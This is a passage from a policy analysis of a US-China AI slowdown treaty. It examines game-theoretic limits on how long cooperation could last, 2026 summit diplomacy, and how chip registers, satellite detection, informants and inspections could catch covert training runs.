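If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would shrink to 3.45 months and cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause would remain, and the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Other changes move the date as follows:

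| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never starts |
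| The takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The example also assumes a fixed 12-month window for catching a cheating leader. If that window shrank with compute as well, and a leader needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to make its cheating decisive, the date would move to month 12.4.

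The meaning of "decisive" matters even more. Gan assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage if it overtakes the frozen leader, however briefly. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first is decisive, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating, and the deadline on its side disappears.

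The 32 percent chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared extinction would want much better odds. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of Gan's figure to hold a cheating country's chance of success to 10 percent even at the start of the pause.

The deadline in the model results from growth in compute, so an agreement that also stopped the installation of new AI chips would remove the deadline. Neither draft would stop installation. MIRI's treaty tracks new chips, and Plan A includes building many more data centres during the deal.

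Plan A's five-year pause would have to last about three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's example. Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries by publishing algorithms and raising capabilities together, and a narrower gap tends to shorten cooperation. Gan finds that when the countries are equal, cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is decisive, and ends in month 12.4 if a lead has to reach 12 months to be decisive. Plan A therefore needs much cheaper or better monitoring than Gan's example has.

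The payoffs also depend on both governments believing in the danger. If one of them thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero and Gan's other numbers are unchanged, it gains 0.6 from cooperation instead of 1.5, and the critical window grows from 6.89 months to 54. An agreement can then start only if monitoring costs less than a quarter of Gan's figure.

Extreme danger causes a different problem. If a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, which makes its threat to restart empty. At the 80 percent risk in Gan's takeoff scenario, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

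### Talks about incidents and talks about pace

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the talks achieved little because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in late September. At the second meeting, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from the White House and China's State Council that match except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese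 one uses "AI".

Setting out American aims before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Bessent ruling one out in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

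Xi has been more willing to talk about danger. In Washington he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules. But a country can endorse human control while developing AI as fast as it likes. Xi's statements are evidence that China would discuss safety, but only weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown.

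Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement could prevent a terrible mistake, but it does not limit what either country trains. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

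An agreement to warn each other about AI incidents is much easier to make than an agreement to slow AI development. A warning about a runaway AI helps the country that receives it and does the sender little harm beyond some embarrassment. Neither country has to open its data centres to inspectors or worry about falling behind.

The channel could help in an emergency like the one in RAND's exercise, where the players wanted a private line to China. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Governments also can't share what they don't know, and in May 2026 even OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what their agents were doing.

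*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends talks in which the two governments exchange technical practices but don't negotiate an arms-control deal or export controls. IFP, an American think tank, wants the same talks to prepare ways of verifying a future slowdown. Its proposal seems compatible with theirs, at least initially, because engineers can test inspection methods before either government promises to slow down. Testing them early would also shorten the delay if the governments later decided to do so.

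Other diplomacy has similar limits. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year would be fast for a treaty, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027.

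### Keeping the lead or ending the race

Anthropic argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a paper it released during the May summit. According to Fudan University's summary, the paper argues that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models. It warns that Chinese laboratories could still narrow the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting chips abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

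Amodei shares this concern. Whoever controls the most powerful AI might gain a permanent military advantage, and an authoritarian government could use it to suppress its own people and dominate others. A lead also gives democracies time for safety work. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe American pause from 12 to 15.2 months.

The lead could even help produce a deal. Plan A argues that China would be less willing to sign if it were not behind, and Gan finds that a larger advantage in compute leaves more time to respond to cheating. Both points count against trading "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese commitments. The extra chips would speed up a secret Chinese programme just as the United States agreed to stop.

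But measures to preserve the lead make talks harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in rented data centres abroad. Bessent said that Chinese companies were already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy, because China was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If it catches up, American export controls will lose much of their value in negotiations.

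The argument against racing is that winning does not help a country that cannot control the AI it has built. In Gan's scenario of a full-speed race, the leader's own AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk, and the follower's for 13. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate how a government could worry almost entirely about its rival while its own companies were the greater danger.

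Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved has good reason to prefer an American lead to a joint slowdown, because the AI would do what its owner wanted and the remaining question would be who owned it. For someone who thinks alignment is unsolved, an American superintelligence and a Chinese one are about equally dangerous. The many people between these positions could reasonably protect the lead now and offer to trade it for a joint slowdown later, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

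### A deal made in a hurry

Governments that dismiss the danger today may change their minds after a disaster. In Plan A, Washington proposes the deal only after several shocks like the unveiling of Claude Mythos. Astral Codex Ten borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever already has a plan. Scher and colleagues also want measures ready for when leaders decide to act.

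Negotiators would then have to improvise anything that had not been prepared in advance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology to monitor activity inside a rival's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI takes about 15 months to make half of its capability gains. If work on the technology began only then, about three months of the takeoff would remain.

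A crisis deal would therefore probably begin with a much cruder measure, such as the ban on all compute-heavy AI research that *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes. In Plan A, the two countries adopt this ban for about six months in 2029. They could enforce it by declaring their chips and letting inspectors visit, without giving anyone access to their algorithms.

However, such a ban could also stop safety research. In Gan's model, if the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent without safety research during the pause and 29 percent with it. An emergency halt could give negotiators time to work out better terms, but they would need to let safety research resume quickly.

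## Whether violations could be detected and stopped

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's claim to have stopped training stronger models, so an agreement between them would need inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that anybody with enough computing power to break the agreement must be under some form of control. Inspectors would have to keep newly made chips on a register, find chips already hidden, and stop registered sites from doing forbidden work.

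As AI methods improve, a forbidden training run needs fewer chips and more people can afford one. Each way of detecting these runs stops working below a certain amount of compute, which Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point". Satellites, for example, can spot a site with 100,000 chips but not one that fits in a shipping container.

| Task | Main methods | Readiness | Effect of smaller forbidden runs |
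|---|---|---|---|
| Register new chips | Factory inspections, tracking, export controls | Could largely start now | Small, until secret factories become practical |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity and sales records, informants | Works now for large sites | Breaks down below roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents |
| Control registered sites | Inspectors, cameras, repeated calculations, monitors on chips | Visits could start now, most technical methods need years | More sites to check, and less room for error |

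Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Yet the eight published proposals they compared concentrate on registered sites.

### Registering new chips

Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left production and track it to a registered data centre. If the tracking stopped working, governments could halt production. As the forbidden training runs got smaller, a small secret factory would eventually become worth building, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

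Inspectors also need to know that chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), compares two ways to check. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which could begin immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, they can check locations remotely. Servers around the world send a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. This avoids visits, but it needs new chips or an extra processor, and anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore.

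Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to require chips to have location checks that owners cannot switch off. He would also steer small buyers toward renting chips in large data centres instead of owning them, because chips spread among thousands of owners would be very hard to recover.

Without a register of chips, American export controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, and nearly as much as the world's largest AI site had in November 2026.

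Some sellers advertised smuggled chips openly. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The server listings that mentioned stock offered about 1,200 chips on average. Sellers worked through foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. Fortune (2026) reports a much larger case, in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

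Comparing import records with inventories can reveal missing chips. Epoch AI cites reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, but a treaty inspector would have good reason to ask where they were.

Epoch AI's central guess is that only a quarter of the diverted compute has been detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. A country that needed ten shipments, each with an independent 25 percent chance of discovery, would have a 94 percent chance of being caught at least once. But shipments are often discovered only after the chips have gone, and inspectors can learn that a country has cheated without learning where the chips are.

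A treaty would probably reduce smuggling, because selling these chips is legal inside China today and Beijing has no obligation to stop it. The chips already there are a bigger problem, because the register would be incomplete from its first day unless their owners declared them. Some owners, such as the Chinese military, would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of procurement documents, finds that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American chips. The United States would also face demands to open its own military data centres.

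### Finding hidden chips

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would normally belong to something much larger, so it would stand out in satellite images. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary:

| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
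| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

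Data centres are similarly hard to identify from electricity records. Their steady power use day and night distinguishes them from offices, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. Utilities would also have to hand over the records, whereas satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit each one. Visiting all those above 0.1 megawatts would be much harder, because there were between 10,000 and 30,000.

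All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Sales records put only a loose limit on its size. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

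Informants may be more useful than satellites, since somebody has to build the site and work there. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. These measures need little new technology, but smaller sites have fewer employees who might talk.

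### How long until a forbidden run can hide?

Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 H100s three months to train today. If the compute needed halves every h months, the same run will fit on N chips after

t = h × log₂(100,000 / N)

months. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which means h is about 3.6 months. Its 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still faster estimate.

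| Estimate | h | Fits on 10,000 chips | Fits on 1,000 chips | Fits on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of Epoch AI's range | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Carlsmith's starting estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| MIRI's fast estimate | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

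Epoch AI's best guess is that two years from now, a training run that today needs a conspicuous site would need only 1,000 chips and cooling equipment like a hospital's. The nuclear test ban came more than nine years after the test that prompted it. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, governments would have more than six years before training runs became this easy to hide, and a treaty negotiated at an ordinary pace might still arrive in time.

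These estimates are uncertain, partly because many improvements work best on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two such improvements: a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for runs of 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, and that nearly all of this gain came from the transformer.

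A hidden cluster could still be large enough to benefit from the methods that fail in tiny experiments. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, roughly four million times as much as each run in Forethought's calculation.

Detection also depends on how much computation a training run is allowed to use. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could pass in 23 days and 100 H100s in a container could pass in under eight months. Satellites already cannot be relied on to find clusters this small, so the treaty would have to depend on its register and on informants. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach. But if training methods became ten times more efficient each year, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as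 one trained with 10^27 FLOP today.

### Controlling registered sites

Inspectors know where the chips are at a registered site, but they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. The site could declare every job it runs, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs elsewhere to see whether the results matched. The owner would then try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run.

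A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed takes about 560,000. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. Repeating the jobs would also require a data centre that both countries trusted with their secrets, and none exists yet.

Scher and Thiergart discuss several technical methods:

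- **Power measurements** might reveal whether chips are training a model or answering users, but a state that wanted to cheat could probably disguise the pattern.
- **Slow connections** would let a group of perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but send little data outside. They could still send users text, but could not efficiently exchange the far larger volumes of data needed to train a model together. This would take only minor changes to existing technology.
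- **Secure monitoring processors** would sit beside the AI chips, record samples of their memory and control which other chips they could contact. One version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips.

Most of the methods in the report need years of development, but giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

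Chips at different sites can also train one model together over the internet. Under MIRI's draft, 63 clusters small enough to escape monitoring would together hold as many chips as a hidden site with 1,000 chips. Training over long distances is less efficient, but AI companies keep publishing better methods. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheat might disguise that traffic.

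Monitoring how chips are used can also compromise their users' privacy. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything that people and companies do with AI. By its account, the plan would let only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stored their conversations. One of Plan A's creators replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance could be worse if AI developed without a deal. Slow connections are less intrusive than most alternatives because inspectors do not need to read anything.

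### Distillation and downloadable models

A limit on training also fails if a violator can copy a model that already exists. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique, and people disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the Chinese military was buying models distilled from American ones.

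A treaty that limits training compute therefore does not limit what a country can build. If American companies kept selling access to their best models, a secret Chinese project could learn from them with far less compute than the original developers used. The treaty might have to restrict who could use the strongest models, or keep them from becoming dangerous in the first place.

Downloadable models are even harder to control. The leading ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a frontier model takes only a few chips, even if training it took far more. Once thousands of people had downloaded a model that could do AI research, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. A ban on releasing such models therefore has to take effect before the first one is released.

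Even a government that destroyed every copy of an unreleased model might have no way to prove it, because developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips. Barnett therefore argues for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. But governments would then have to act before seeing what the models could do.

### Policing research

Scher lists 28 ways to support or verify a ban on research that would undermine limits on hardware. Some target secret projects, with informants, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Others target known AI companies, for example by placing full-time auditors inside them, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

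Experiments are often too small to detect. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters. Inspectors could check the code of training runs on registered chips for unfamiliar methods. A violator could still invent a method in secret, but would have trouble using it on a large scale.

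The number of people to watch is fairly small, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If methods then improved at a tenth of Epoch AI's best-guess rate, it would take 20 years instead of two before a forbidden training run could fit on 1,000 chips. Progress might slow by less, because the researchers who carried on would probably include well-funded state teams. AI systems could also replace many of the researchers who stopped, and they are much easier to copy and hide than people.

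A research ban would considerably restrict scientists' freedom. They might have to register projects in advance, submit papers to censors and let inspectors monitor their work devices. American law provides a precedent by treating information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment somebody produces it, but computer scientists are used to publishing code openly.

Screening people would also produce false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 researchers were working on a secret project and a lie detector was right 80 percent of the time, it would flag 16 of them along with nearly 2,000 innocent people. Scher thinks weak signals could still prompt further investigation. That is reasonable if the people flagged are only interviewed, but not if they lose their jobs or passports.

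Scher warns that governments could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Automated code review could reduce the intrusion by showing inspectors only suspected violations, although both sides would have to trust the AI reviewer. Rewards for informants carry less risk of abuse and could start sooner. The most intrusive measures, such as confining researchers to secure buildings without their own phones, are hard to justify unless milder ones have failed.

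### Could a covert project win?

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have a less than 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to matter. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently. Under that assumption, the group thinks a Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

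In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the secret project has one two-hundredth of the compute used in open research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda, a takeoff with a tenth of the compute would be about six times slower. If the same relationship held for a two-hundredth of the compute, progress would be about 60 times slower. Gan's square-root relationship gives a slowdown of only 14 times, but a one-year takeoff would still last 14 years, longer than the 11 years between the deal and the restart in Plan A.

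The estimate is plausible for a project that starts with ordinary models and does its own research. A project that stole a much better model, or copied one through distillation, could skip many of those years. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

One reader objected that China could treat slowing the United States as a goal in itself. It could sign the deal, run a secret project and benefit even if the project failed, because the United States would still have slowed down. But China would also get that benefit by complying, so the American slowdown is a reason to sign the deal, and cheating would put it at risk.

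A better reason to cheat is that a secret project would leave a country better prepared if the deal collapsed, which the AI Futures Project itself admits might well happen. This motive also applies to the United States, and it remains even if the chance of outright success is low, so inspectors should expect attempts at cheating.

The risk of being caught can still outweigh the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, a successful cheat gains 0.7 over honest cooperation, and one caught in time loses 1.5. If a project that failed undetected left the cheat no worse off, a 10 percent chance of success would be worth 0.07, and a 5 percent chance of being caught would be enough to offset it. Insurance would raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, as would a government's belief that it could deny everything.

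### Enforcement short of force

The mildest response to a suspected violation is to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request one at short notice at any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. An AI treaty could make inspections routine, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

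If inspectors found something suspicious, they could have the site switched off while they investigated. A shutdown would be quick and easy to reverse, though expensive if the suspicion was mistaken. Governments could also prosecute the people and companies involved. That would work best against private offenders, since a state is unlikely to punish scientists for following its orders.

A state that refused to cooperate could lose deliveries of new chips, access to rented computing and eventually its trade with treaty members. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough to deal with a small number of countries that stayed outside the treaty. Such pressure would be much less effective against China or the United States, whose trading partners would suffer as well. A ban on chip deliveries would also work slowly. If the rest of the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a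 year, the offender's stock would take about nine months to halve relative to it, and a secret project would keep the chips it already had.

These steps have to fit within the response window. The minimum window in Gan's example is 6.9 months. If inspectors took four of those months to become suspicious and diplomats argued for another two, less than a month would remain to stop the project.

Agreeing on what happened could take much of that time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can show that missiles are in the air. Evidence of an AI violation might be an unexplained electricity bill that experts disagree about. A treaty could avoid some of this disagreement by counting refusal to admit inspectors within a week as a violation in itself, so that nobody would have to prove what was inside the building.

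If all this failed, the other countries could suspend the agreement and resume their own development. That threat would be believable only if they had kept their chips and research teams ready, and carrying it out would restart the race.
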